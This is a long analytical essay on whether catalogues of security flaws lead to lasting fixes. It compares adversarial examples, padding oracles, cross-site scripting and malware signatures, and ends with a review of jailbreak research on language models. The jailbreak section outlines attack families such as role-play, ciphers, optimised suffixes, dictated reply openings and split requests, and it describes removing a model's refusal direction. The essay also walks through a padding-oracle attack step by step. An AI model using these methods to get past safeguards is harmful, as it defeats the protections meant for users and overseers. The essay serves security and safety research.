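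The defender also has to estimate p by running the classifier many times on each image. Even if every vote agrees, it takes 688 votes to be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* makes the same two criticisms of smoothing in general, that it needs a lot of computation and that the distances it can guarantee are typically smaller than changes people fail to notice. The proof also guarantees only that the label will not change, so an image the classifier gets wrong stays wrong.

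Other methods can prove robustness at the full budget, but they greatly reduce accuracy. The only model described as verifiably robust on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

### The record on RobustBench

RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a response to a 2019 checklist in which Carlini and colleagues called for varied attacks and for checks that each attack had run long enough. One of the four uses no gradients, so hiding the gradient does not stop it. The leaderboard also records a lower score for a model when someone finds a better attack on it.

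The table shows how the best CIFAR-10 result has changed, by the year in which researchers published the model.

| Year | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 points in the first two years and by less than 8 in the next four. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked the 2024 model, by Bartoldson and colleagues, first. That model classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, while the best undefended models reach 99.5%. The best robust accuracy for CIFAR-100 on RobustBench is only 42.66%.

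Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million synthetic images, using more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. They also trained many smaller models to see how robustness depends on the size of the network, the amount of data and the quality of the synthetic images. They fitted the loss to a formula of the form

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants, two of which (B and E) depend on image quality. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. From this they predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Matching people would take about 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

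That estimate extends the trend to almost a billion times the computation of their largest model, so the exact figure is very uncertain. It also assumes the training methods of 2024. It is much better evidence that scaling up those methods will not work than that the problem cannot be solved.

### The property is only a stand-in

Some of the remaining 10% comes from labels that no longer fit the images. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original labels. One started as a horse, but people no longer saw a horse in it. Under the formal rule, "horse" is still the correct answer, so a classifier that saw exactly as people do would fail the test about 10% of the time.

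The rule also leaves out many harmless changes. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that shifting an image sideways by one pixel makes almost no difference to a viewer but usually counts as a large change under the standard measures of distance. Researchers want a classifier to give the same answer whenever a person would, but nobody can write that down as a formula, so they use distance instead. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, call robustness within a fixed distance necessary but not sufficient. They argue that language models make such problems harder still, and describe even this "toy" version as largely unsolved.

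Even if the rule matched human vision perfectly, there would be nowhere to enforce it. A database's parser can check input against an exact grammar, and a bounds check can compare an index with the array's length. A component that enforced robustness would need the right label for each new image, which is what the classifier itself is meant to work out. Keeping the label constant is easy if it doesn't have to be correct, since a classifier could label every image a cat. Smoothing keeps the label constant within a small distance, but its correctness still depends on the underlying network. Exact checking is also hard. Gilmer and colleagues note that computing robustness under the standard rules is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method can do it efficiently for every network.

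### Competing explanations

Understanding what causes adversarial examples might show designers what to change. Early researchers blamed overfitting and the complicated, non-linear functions that networks compute. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that the main cause was instead that networks behave too much like linear functions.

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights. With 3,072 values and ε = 8/255, these individually invisible changes add up to about 96 times the effect of moving one typical value from its minimum to its maximum. This linear account also helps explain why an adversarial example for one network often fools another, since networks trained on similar data may learn similar weights.

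The explanation based on linear behaviour led to a fast attack, which made adversarial training practical for the first time. It was less successful as a guide to new designs. Thermometer encoding was designed to break up the linear behaviour, but Athalye and colleagues found that it mainly kept attacks from getting useful gradients.

In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples come from *non-robust features*, patterns that help to predict the label but that people cannot see and small changes can reverse. They altered images so that a network classified a dog as a cat, for example, then labelled the altered dogs as cats and trained a new network on them. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new network still did fairly well on ordinary photographs, so it must have learned something useful from the invisible changes. On this account, networks are vulnerable because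 they are trained to use anything that predicts the label, and a repair would have to stop them from using some of the information that makes them accurate.

Both accounts may be partly right, since a network could respond almost linearly to features that people cannot see. Neither has settled the question. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) treats the problem theoretically for a common type of image network. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) proposes another diagnosis in its title.

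### Would a real attacker play by these rules?

Gilmer and colleagues objected that the standard problem had little to do with security. They looked for a real system in which an attacker would need to make a change nobody could notice, but found no compelling example. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to get past software that recognises the broadcast, but can crop the picture because viewers do not mind. Spammers can design an image from scratch instead of making small changes to a particular photograph.

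A popular example in the research was a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues replied that an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Either attack works in any light and takes no knowledge of machine learning. A car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway. A classifier that resists invisible changes but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs might leave passengers less safe.

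Carlini agrees that nobody is going to attack a real system by making it mistake a cat for guacamole, but thinks such examples point to a basic weakness of machine-learning models. Carlini also suggests that the standard problem may have been too hard, because it gives the attacker complete access to the model. Real attackers usually know less about the model but have far more freedom in what they can change. A solution to the standard problem would therefore have left many practical attacks open, though failure under such tight limits on changes is still a bad sign for harder problems.

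### Better tests

The clearest progress has been in how researchers test defences. In 2017 the designers of seven of the ten detection methods had not released their code, even after Carlini and Wagner contacted them. In 2020 the code for all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined was public or available on request. The thesis *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits their paper's guidelines with greatly reducing the number of weak defences that gain attention. Carlini now claims he can tell within two days whether a defence for image classifiers works.

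Standard tests have helped, but they have not replaced adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. MeanSparse, a modification of Bartoldson and colleagues' best model, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have ranked it first. An adaptive attack lowered this to 73.10%, slightly below the original model's score. Bunzel still reports 75.28% as the best result. RobustBench invites adaptive attacks because designers could otherwise tune their defences to AutoAttack. It also restricts entries that use randomness or run an optimisation loop, because these techniques often hinder gradient attacks without making the model more robust.

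Not everyone has adopted these habits. In the same talk, Carlini demonstrated an attack on a defence published that year at IEEE S&P, a top computer security conference. The classifier was 92% accurate on ordinary images, and when Carlini ran the designers' own attack on a sample of them, its accuracy rose to 100%. An attack should lower accuracy, so this one was probably going in the wrong direction. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse it, and accuracy fell to 5%.

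## Signs that a catalogue is leading to a fix

The size and quality of a catalogue are poor predictors of whether a fix is coming. Research on adversarial examples has thousands of papers, a precise definition and strong tests, but no fix for the whole class of attacks, while the first article about SQL injection included one. Six other signs from the four histories are better predictors, though some only become visible late.

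1. One security property covers all known variants. To check this, an observer writes the property down and goes through the catalogue to see whether every exploit breaks it. Exploits that break no written rule count against it, and so does harmless input that the rule forbids.
2. An enforcement point exists for the property. The observer should be able to name a component that the defender controls and say what it would check. It is a bad sign if that component would have to solve the problem the whole system was built to solve.
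3. The classification predicts variants that people find later. The prediction has to be in print before the exploit is. New attacks that fit none of the categories count against the classification, as do categories so loose that any attack would fit.
4. Closed classes stay closed, so new attacks need new ideas. The observer looks at attacks on systems that already have the fix. If a slightly altered version of an old exploit works on them, the "fix" was only a mitigation.
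5. Claims about defences survive adaptive attacks by outsiders. It matters who attacked, what they knew and how long they tried. A defence that falls to existing techniques soon after publication counts against the field, while one that no outsider has attacked is no evidence either way.
6. The cost of the fix is bearable or falling. Cost includes slower programs, rewritten code, lost accuracy and the trouble of getting many organisations to change together. If people have deployed only cheaper, partial measures for years, the cost is probably still too high.

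### The four histories compared

| Sign | SQL injection | Memory corruption | Speculative execution | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security property | input acts only as a value | every access stays inside a live object | wrong guesses reveal nothing extra | small changes keep the label, a stand-in for human judgement |
| Enforcement point | the database's parser | compiler and run-time checks | the processor, so far in research designs | none |
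| Predicted variants | few | some, from patterns of error | several, confirmed by experiment | new examples, but few new kinds of attack |
| Closed classes | closed wherever programmers use parameters | closed in safe code, reopened under mitigations | original Meltdown closed, Spectre v2 reopened | none closed at useful budgets |
| Adaptive attacks | parameters hold, filters fail | memory safety holds, mitigations fail | mixed | most defences fail, adversarial training partly holds |
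| Cost of the fix | low for new code | high for decades, now falling | high | high, and no complete fix to buy |

All four fields have a formal property, so having one does not distinguish them. It matters more whether the property describes what people want. Memory safety does this well, while the distance rule for images does it badly.

Successful prediction also doesn't distinguish catalogues that lead to fixes from those that don't. The best predictions came from the classification of speculative execution attacks, but Spectre is still a problem. SQL injection has a fix, even though its classification into seven types was little use for prediction. Prediction is good evidence that researchers understand a flaw, but they may understand it and still have no practical way to remove it.

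An enforcement point is the most useful sign to check for early. SQL injection and memory corruption had one from the start, but adversarial examples still have none.

Two of the signs, exploit classes that stay closed and defences that survive adaptive attack, closely match whether a field found a lasting fix, but partly because they measure that outcome. If a class stays closed, there is more or less by definition a fix for the whole class. These two signs are therefore better for judging whether a particular defence works than for forecasting whether a field will find one.

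The timing of these fixes depended mostly on how practical they were to adopt. C programmers went decades without a memory-safe language they could practically switch to. Many flaws can remain even when a fix is easy to adopt, so a long list of new flaws does not show that a fix is missing. Programmers know how to prevent cross-site scripting, SQL injection and out-of-bounds writes (a kind of memory error), yet these ranked first, second and fifth in MITRE's 2025 list, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities*.

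Signs chosen to fit four known outcomes will fit them, so a fairer test is to ask what an observer could have seen in the early years of other fields.

### Padding oracles

Many encryption methods work on fixed-size blocks, for example 8 bytes, so the sender has to pad the last block. In a common scheme, a message that is three bytes short of a full block gets three extra bytes, each with the value 3. The receiver decrypts the message, checks the padding and removes it.

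Vaudenay, in *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (2002), showed that an attacker can decrypt a message without the key if the receiver reveals whether the padding was valid. The attack works on CBC, then a very common way to chain blocks together. To recover a block of text, the receiver puts the encrypted block c through the decryption function D and combines the result with the encrypted block before it:

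text = D(c) ⊕ previous block

The symbol ⊕ means that each bit of the result is 1 if the two input bits differ. An attacker who changes the previous block therefore changes the text in a predictable way. The attack goes byte by byte:

1. The attacker puts a made-up block in front of c and sends the pair.
2. The attacker tries different values for the last byte of the made-up block until the receiver accepts the padding. The text then almost certainly ends in 1, the shortest valid padding.
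3. Suppose the value that worked was 75. The last byte of D(c) must be 75 ⊕ 1 = 74.
4. In the real message, the block before c ended in, say, 11. The last byte of the real text is 74 ⊕ 11 = 65, the code for the letter A.
5. The attacker now makes the text end in 2 and varies the byte before it until the receiver accepts 2, 2 as padding. This gives the next byte, and so on.

Each byte takes 128 attempts on average, so a block of 8 bytes takes about 1,024. Guessing the whole block at once could take 2^64 attempts. In the TENEX password attack, the attacker saved effort in the same way, by checking one character at a time.

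Vaudenay examined several repairs that do not work. A similar attack worked against encrypting everything twice in CBC mode. Another mode had a security proof, but the proof assumed the attacker never saw the receiver's reaction, and Vaudenay's method recovered part of the mode's secret key. Vaudenay recommended attaching an authentication code to the padded message and having the receiver verify it before looking at the padding. SSH2, a protocol for logging in to remote machines, already used this order when its optional authentication was on. TLS, which protects web connections, added the code before the padding, so a server had to process the padding before it could check the code.

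Later the same year, Black and Urtubia, in *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes*, examined eight padding schemes and found that six leaked information. They argued that the real problem was that attackers could change an encrypted message in a known way and have the receiver accept it as genuine, rather than the padding itself. As long as that was possible, they wrote, such leaks were "bound to crop up again and again". They wanted encryption to provide *ciphertext integrity*, which means that nobody without the key can produce a new message that the receiver accepts. If the receiver checks this first, it rejects every altered block in the same way, and the attacker learns nothing about the padding.

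The signs visible in 2002 thus favoured a lasting fix. One property covered all the variants, the decryption routine could enforce it, and the prediction was clear. Black and Urtubia also knew of several schemes that added integrity with very little overhead. When the developers of the encryption library OpenSSL warned of a timing variant in 2003, a reader pointed to Black and Urtubia's paper in the mailing-list thread *OpenSSL Security Advisory*.

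The prediction about variants came true. Vaudenay had thought the attack impractical against TLS because one wrong guess ended the connection. Other researchers got around this by attacking email programs that kept reconnecting and sending the same password. In *Lucky Thirteen* (2013), AlFardan and Paterson recovered text from TLS by careful timing. ImperialViolet's *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013) describes this as another way to carry out Vaudenay's attack. OpenSSL's patch for Lucky Thirteen introduced a new leak because the patched software sent different error messages in different cases.

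In *Scalable Scanning and Automatic Classification of TLS Padding Oracle Vulnerabilities*, Merget, Somorovsky and colleagues (2019) scanned the million most popular websites for padding oracles. They sent servers messages with 25 combinations of good and bad padding and authentication codes, and counted a server as vulnerable only if its responses to them differed in the same way in three scans. About 1.83% of the servers were vulnerable, in 93 distinguishable ways. Some servers closed the connection differently after different errors, so an attacker would not have needed precise timing.

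The class fix reached the TLS standard in 2018, when version 1.3 dropped every encryption method without built-in authentication. The current text, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), keeps that rule. In *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, Helme (2026) found version 1.3 on 576,464 popular sites and version 1.2, which still allows CBC, on 70,395, down from 180,121 four years earlier. HTTP Archive's *Security* found one of the main CBC methods on less than 1% of connections. These surveys record the method a server chose for a modern visitor. Some of these servers may still accept CBC from an old program, so the figures probably understate how much of the flaw remains.

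Readers could have predicted the outcome from these signs, but not the 16-year wait for the standard. Computing an authentication code took little processing time. Changing a protocol was harder because the programs at both ends of a connection have to support the new version, and a server that drops the old version can no longer serve visitors whose software supports nothing newer.

### Cross-site scripting

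Cross-site scripting, or XSS, is the web-page counterpart of SQL injection. A site puts one visitor's text into a page, and another visitor's browser runs part of that text as a script, which can then use the second visitor's account. In February 2000 the CERT Coordination Center, which handled reports of security incidents, warned of the attack and advised developers to filter or encode untrusted text.

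The property that a visitor's text must never run as code was easy to state even then, but it was much less clear where to enforce it. Many sites searched input for script tags, which failed because browsers also accept scripts in links and image attributes. Browsers also repair badly written pages, so text that passes a filter can turn into a working script.

Automatic escaping works better because the software that assembles the page can treat each piece of text according to where it will go. In an ordinary paragraph, it turns `<` into `&lt;`, which the browser displays as a less-than sign. In a link, it has to reject addresses that begin with `javascript:`, since these can run a script even if they contain no special characters to convert. Parameterised queries use the same idea.

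This protects pages that a server assembles. As sites moved more work into the browser, a page's own scripts began to insert text, and mistakes in those scripts caused *DOM XSS*. In *Trusted Types*, Kotowicz (2021) counted around 60 browser functions that can turn text into active content. A programmer could misuse any of them anywhere in an application, so an observer in the 2000s could reasonably have said that no enforcement point existed.

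Browser makers built Trusted Types to restrict the functions that can turn text into running code. When it is switched on, these functions accept only values from an approved policy instead of plain text. A policy is a small piece of code that makes the text safe or rejects it, so reviewers can concentrate on the policies instead of reading the whole application. By mid-2021 Google had moved 130 services to Trusted Types and had seen no DOM XSS in them. Kotowicz reviewed earlier confirmed reports and found that Trusted Types would have prevented at least 61% of them. Many of the rest came from faulty code for cleaning up HTML. The browser checks that a value went through a policy, but it cannot check whether the policy makes the text safe.

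Google's *Secure by Design* covers a longer period, three years, in which hundreds of applications that combined automatic escaping, Trusted Types and several other protections received fewer than one XSS report a year in total, even though Google pays outsiders for such reports. Because the protections overlap, it is unclear from these figures how much each one contributed.

Few other sites have followed. In June 2026, Report URI's *10 years of watching the web*, based on Helme's crawl, found Trusted Types required on 318 of 819,002 sites, or about 0.04%. HTTP Archive reports one particular Trusted Types policy on more than 12% of mobile pages but has no direct explanation for it. The policy is identical everywhere and sends its reports to an Android-related address, so it may come from a single supplier, and the 12% figure is weak evidence that many site owners have chosen to adopt the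 fix.

Report URI, which sells tools for monitoring website security settings, found that protections spread when hosting companies or browsers turn them on by default, and stall when each site has to configure them. To adopt Trusted Types, a site may also have to change its code. Visual Studio Code, a program editor with nearly a million lines of code, broke the Trusted Types rules in 108 places. Its developers could fix three quarters of these trivially, but the rest took more thought.

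Defenses against cross-site scripting (XSS) are becoming easier to adopt. The Web platform features explorer's *February 2026 release notes* (2026) list Trusted Types as newly available across browsers that month, nearly six years after Chrome introduced it. Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* (2026) describes a safe replacement for the most commonly misused function, which makes Trusted Types easier to turn on. According to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026), Firefox's developers are exploring a built-in policy that would stop a whole class of XSS without changes to a site's code.

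The early signs therefore made a fix for DOM XSS look less likely than it was. An enforcement point may be missing only because nobody has built it yet. Browser makers could add one because they controlled the browser and could specify exactly what to check, which was whether a value had come from a policy. Researchers have no equally exact specification for adversarial examples, and writing one is harder than building a new component.

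### Malware signatures

Antivirus programs have traditionally recognised malware by its *signature*, a pattern of bytes taken from a known sample. A signature database is perhaps the purest example of a catalogue used as a defence.

In 1984 Fred Cohen, who gave the first formal treatment of computer viruses, proved that no program can correctly decide for every program whether it is a virus. If such a detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector classifies it as harmless. The detector would be wrong about this program either way, because the program spreads if classified as harmless and does nothing if classified as a virus.

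Cohen's proof alone would have been a poor basis for predicting whether a lasting fix was possible. Similar proofs show that no tool can find every memory error in every C program, but safe languages still prevent memory errors. Their compilers can reject any program they cannot verify, including some harmless ones, and leave other checks until the program runs. Cohen's proof likewise doesn't rule out blocking programs without first proving them malicious.

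The other signs were clearer evidence that signatures would not lead to a lasting fix. Cohen could define a virus by how it copies itself, but whether software in general is malicious depends on what its user wants. A program that encrypts a disk may be a security product or an extortion tool. An operating system can decide which programs to start, but it has no exact test for harm. Attackers can also change the bytes of an old program without changing what it does, and they can buy the scanner and adjust the program until it passes. A signature therefore does not stop even a narrow class of malicious programs for long.

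An observer in the late 1980s could have seen most of this and predicted that the database would keep growing, as it did. Symantec, one of the largest antivirus companies, reported writing about 1.7 million new signatures in 2008 and 2.9 million in 2009, roughly half of all the signatures it had ever written.

The more durable defences work without having to identify malicious programs. A *sandbox* limits what a program can reach. Cohen had considered the extreme version in 1984. Programs that share nothing cannot infect one another, but few users would accept such a system. An *allow-list* lets the operating system run only approved programs. The system can check approval exactly, by verifying a program's digital signature before starting it. Apple has used this approach on the iPhone since it opened its App Store in 2008.

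Approved programs can still do harm. The Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, installed components signed with keys stolen from two hardware companies. An approved program may also contain a memory error that lets an attacker take it over, and an office program may run malicious instructions from a document. Somebody also has to decide what goes on the approved list. Phone owners have largely accepted that restriction, but many personal computer users want to run whatever they choose.

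Millions of catalogued samples probably helped persuade companies that scanning could not keep up. But Cohen's paper had described the limits of detection and the case for isolation when there were hardly any viruses to catalogue.

### How far to trust the signs

There are only seven cases. Four of them supplied the signs, so only the other three can test them, and that test is made with hindsight. Black and Urtubia's paper is easy to pick out of the literature of 2002 now because they turned out to be right. An observer at the time would also have seen proposals for better padding and new modes of encryption, including some submitted to the US standards institute NIST that Vaudenay found vulnerable. Someone who trusted those proposals might have expected a quick fix of the wrong kind.

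The score also depends on how broadly one defines a class. Meltdown counts as a success if the class is only the original flaw, but not if it includes all of speculative execution. For malware, the score depends on whether one considers an allow-list a fix or a decision to give up some of what a computer can do.

The sample also favours well-known cases. Long public contests between attackers and defenders attract surveys and histories, while format string flaws, which nearly disappeared within about a decade, receive much less attention. Fields in which researchers published a few attacks and then lost interest are even harder to find. A sample with more of these lesser-known cases might show that easy fixes are more common than these seven cases suggest, or that many catalogues never lead to a fix.

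A proper test would score fields whose outcome is still open, publish the scores with a date, and compare them with what happens. At least two people would need to score each field separately, because judgements such as "bearable cost" are at least as open to disagreement as the older classifications that Bishop and Bailey criticised.

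## What jailbreak papers have explained so far

Research on jailbreaks is a field whose outcome is still open. Researchers and hobbyists began publishing ways around the refusals of AI models soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Most of what they have found belongs to five families:

- role-play, in which the user asks the model to answer as a character without its usual restrictions;
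- encodings, which disguise the request in a cipher, a computer format or a less common language;
- optimised suffixes, which are strings of text, often gibberish, that a program finds by searching for whatever makes a refusal less likely;
- long contexts, in which a very long prompt weakens the effect of safety training;
- gradual pressure, in which the user starts with harmless questions and approaches the forbidden one over several turns.

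Attackers also combine jailbreak techniques. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Nineteen rely on ciphers, and some combine several techniques.

### Surveys that sort by different things

In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) sorted 34 published attacks into seven types by their main mechanism. About two thirds fall into three types: searches guided by the model's own probabilities or gradients, attacks written by a second language model, and attacks that rely on a human strategy such as persuasion. The types can overlap, as when a second language model writes a persuasive appeal, so classifying an attack can require judging which mechanism is the main one.

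*DoubtProbe* (2026), which proposes a defence, sorts attacks into three families: manual ones in ordinary language, ones found by optimisation or search, and automated ones that depend heavily on the structure of the prompt. In *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues sorted attacks by the weakness in training that they exploit, because they thought the way a prompt is built explains little about why it works. Their taxonomy has a category for each of three weaknesses and a fourth for mixtures.

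The surveys sometimes disagree about causes as well as labels. Xu and colleagues put ciphers and foreign languages under "flaws", which they attribute partly to gaps in the data a model first learned from. Peláez-González and colleagues instead base their category for unfamiliar inputs on the idea that the model learned plenty from those data but its safety training covered too little of what it learned. The fix might therefore be to broaden either the original data or the safety training, depending on which explanation is right.

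### Two ways for safety training to fail

That second idea comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). Developers first train a model to continue text from an enormous collection, which is called *pretraining*. They then use far fewer examples to train it to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. *Jailbroken* proposes that this training can go wrong in two ways.

With *competing objectives*, an attacker writes a prompt that puts the model's training to be helpful and produce natural text in conflict with its training to refuse. With *mismatched generalisation*, the attacker uses something the model learned in pretraining that safety training did not cover. For instance, a model may have learned to read a cipher without being trained to refuse requests written in one.

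Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. One attack on the competing objectives told the model how to begin its reply. When they replaced the dictated opening with an ordinary greeting, GPT-4 no longer gave the harmful answers. Another attack banned the usual phrases of a refusal, and it failed on every request when they reversed its rules. These controls are good evidence that the attacks worked for roughly the reason proposed, rather than because any odd instruction confuses a model.

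The attacks built on these two principles succeeded on more than 96% of the requests, and on all 32 requests drawn from the developers' own safety tests, which the developers had specifically tried to make their models refuse. Wei and colleagues did not look at the larger set of 317 requests until they had collected their data, so they could not have tuned the attacks to it.

The 2023 paper also listed other areas that safety training might have missed, including further ciphers, other languages and unusual output formats. Attacks using ciphers and less common languages followed later that year, and one that draws words as pictures made of text followed in 2024. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applies the same two causes to models that also read images. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (October 2026), from an industry consortium, reported that attacks which supply a legitimate-looking purpose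 or a structured output format succeed more often than those which only disguise the wording. Attacks that supply a purpose fit competing objectives, and unusual output formats were on the 2023 list.

This is a fair record, but some of the listed tricks were already circulating when Wei and colleagues wrote. The categories are also so broad that optimised suffixes and gradual pressure, which were not on the list, are easy to explain afterwards as inputs that safety training did not cover. When Canella and colleagues filled in their grid of speculative execution attacks, some predicted attacks did not work. It is hard to think of a jailbreak that would count against mismatched generalisation in the same way.

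*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests a more specific prediction, that techniques a model resists individually will succeed in combination because the combination is further from anything in the model's safety training. The paper presents its results as confirming this. If so, a developer who trains against every technique in the catalogue still has to worry about combinations. A catalogue of 28 techniques has 378 possible pairs and 3,276 possible sets of three.

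### What happens inside the model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues compared these numbers for harmful and harmless requests in 13 open chat models. In each model they found a single pattern, or *direction*, that controlled refusal. When they removed the direction, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. They also examined one optimised suffix, a string added to the end of a request to prevent refusal, and found that it suppressed the direction.

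"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" (2024) reported that chat models' refusals depend on a single direction in their internal activations. This gave people who can edit an open model a new way to switch off its refusals, by removing that direction. The finding was less useful for predicting which new prompts would get past refusals, since many different prompts might suppress the same direction.

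One direction may be too simple an explanation. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that different jailbreaks may act on different internal concepts, and that a strategy that works for requests about violence may fail for requests about cyberattacks. It introduces a method that takes one successful jailbreak at a time and looks for the smallest set of internal changes that would make the model refuse.

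*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) traces which internal features influence which others. In successful attacks, the features associated with safety often stayed active but no longer affected the answer. In one failed attack, the network of influences had 52% fewer features and 76% fewer connections, as if the model had taken a short path to a refusal. Such examples are thin evidence, but if the pattern in successful attacks holds more widely, a monitor that checks only whether safety features are active will miss some jailbreaks.

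Qi and colleagues had a different explanation. They found that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a reply. If the reply gets past those words without a refusal, the model continues much as it would have without safety training. This explains why dictating the opening of the reply works so well, and why programs that search for jailbreak suffixes usually aim for a reply that starts by agreeing.

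Attackers had already found both techniques, so Qi and colleagues explained old variants rather than predicting new ones. But their account predicts that a model should become more robust if developers also train it to stop partway through a harmful reply. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* reports that such training made models significantly more robust to a wide range of jailbreaks. The method also trained the models to forget harmful knowledge, so this isn't a clean test of the prediction.

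The newest proposed explanation concerns how models tell who wrote a text. Chat software marks each piece of text as coming from the developer, the user or the model itself. Willison (2026) summarises work by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, who found that models rely more on a text's style than on these markers. A user's text written in the style of the model's own reasoning can therefore pass for that reasoning. When the researchers reworded such texts to remove the style but keep the meaning, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. This is one of the more testable explanations, since it predicts which changes of wording should matter. It dates from June 2026, so people have had little time to use it to predict new variants.

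### Can anyone write down what must never happen?

Xu and colleagues give a formal definition of a jailbreak. Let P be a forbidden request, T the attacker's way of rewriting it and M the model. A judge then compares the model's reply with the original request. The corresponding security property would be

Judge(M(T(P)), P) = false for every forbidden P and every T

This formula resembles the definitions of SQL injection and speculative leaks, but nobody has defined the judge, which in practice is a person or another language model. The formula also depends on somebody having decided which requests are forbidden.

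In a position paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Rando and colleagues argue that securing language models is harder in three respects than the older problem of adversarial images.

A successful jailbreak is harder to define than a successful attack on an image classifier. Anyone can check whether an image's label has changed, but "harmful" has no formal definition. The attacker also has no natural limit. Researchers restricted changes to an image because turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack. A language model should never produce certain text whatever the prompt, so attackers may use any prompt. By that standard, a user who pastes in harmful text and asks the model to repeat it has technically succeeded, without learning anything.

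Jailbreaks are harder to solve than adversarial images. Text is made of discrete tokens, so an attacker cannot adjust it in small steps along a gradient, as they can with pixels. Automated searches for jailbreaks are therefore inefficient, and human experts still find stronger attacks than programs do. This also makes defense harder, because adversarial training depends on generating strong attacks automatically.

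It is also harder to evaluate, both because of the trouble with judges and because companies update their models without announcing it. A researcher who repeats an experiment may therefore be testing a different system.

Some object to Rando and colleagues' view by saying that the field looks worse only because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be part of the explanation, but still think researchers who want scientific understanding should choose narrower problems they can define. Others say that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues reply that this may be true of typical attacks, but determined attackers still succeed against most models. Still others hope that several imperfect safeguards together will be enough. Rando and colleagues agree that this protects users, but worry that outsiders will find complicated and secret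 systems difficult to test.

One objection is that jailbreaks might be an easier problem than adversarial images. A classifier must label a picture of guacamole "guacamole" but never give a cat that label, so the right answer depends on the input. A model that must never give instructions for making explosives can follow the same rule in every context. If someone could specify the forbidden content exactly, a filter on the model's output could block it, however cleverly the attacker had written the prompt.

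### Harmful answers in harmless pieces

An attacker may be able to get around such a filter without getting any single forbidden answer. Suppose a company will reveal average salaries but never an individual's. If its ten employees earn $50,000 on average, and the nine other than Ann earn $49,000 on average, then Ann's salary must be 10 × $50,000 − 9 × $49,000 = $59,000, even though the rule allows both answers.

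Glukhov and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can split a harmful request to a language model in a similar way, by asking a series of questions that are harmless on their own and combining the answers. Xu and colleagues' formula does not cover this, because it compares one reply with one request. A defender could instead limit how much all the answers together reveal about a forbidden topic. Glukhov and colleagues proved that any such limit also withholds some useful information, since the same facts serve legitimate purposes. The proof does not establish how large the loss must be, and it may be small for topics where few people have a legitimate need for the details.

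In an earlier paper, Glukhov and colleagues argued that no program can always tell whether a text has a forbidden meaning, partly because a user can ask for the answer in a code that the program cannot read. Like Cohen's proof about viruses, this argument rules out a perfect filter but not a cautious one that blocks anything it cannot read.

Wolf and colleagues proved a limit on the model itself in 2023. They treated a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Let α be the weight of the badly behaved part before the conversation starts. After a prompt s, the odds that the model behaves badly are

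α/(1 − α) × P_bad(s)/P_good(s)

where P_bad(s) and P_good(s) are the probabilities that each part would have assigned to the prompt. Suppose α is one in a million, and the attacker can write sentences that are each ten times as likely under the badly behaved part. After six such sentences the odds are about even, and after eight they are about 100 to 1. Unless training reduces α to exactly zero, a long enough prompt of this kind will bring the behaviour back.

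Real models may not divide as neatly as Wolf and colleagues' 2023 theorem assumes, and the theorem does not apply to filters outthe model. However, it correctly suggested that longer prompts could weaken safeguards, although it did not identify which long prompts would work. In 2024, Anil and colleagues found that very long prompts did weaken safeguards, and that the effect grew with length.

### Counting successes

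Most jailbreak papers report an attack success rate, which depends heavily on how replies are judged. Early studies searched replies for stock refusal phrases and counted everything else as a success. Language models have mostly replaced this test, but many of these judges still count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it contains nothing harmful. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 forbidden requests, but only 20 of the answers would help anyone. Such a judge would report a 60% success rate instead of the 20% that matters.

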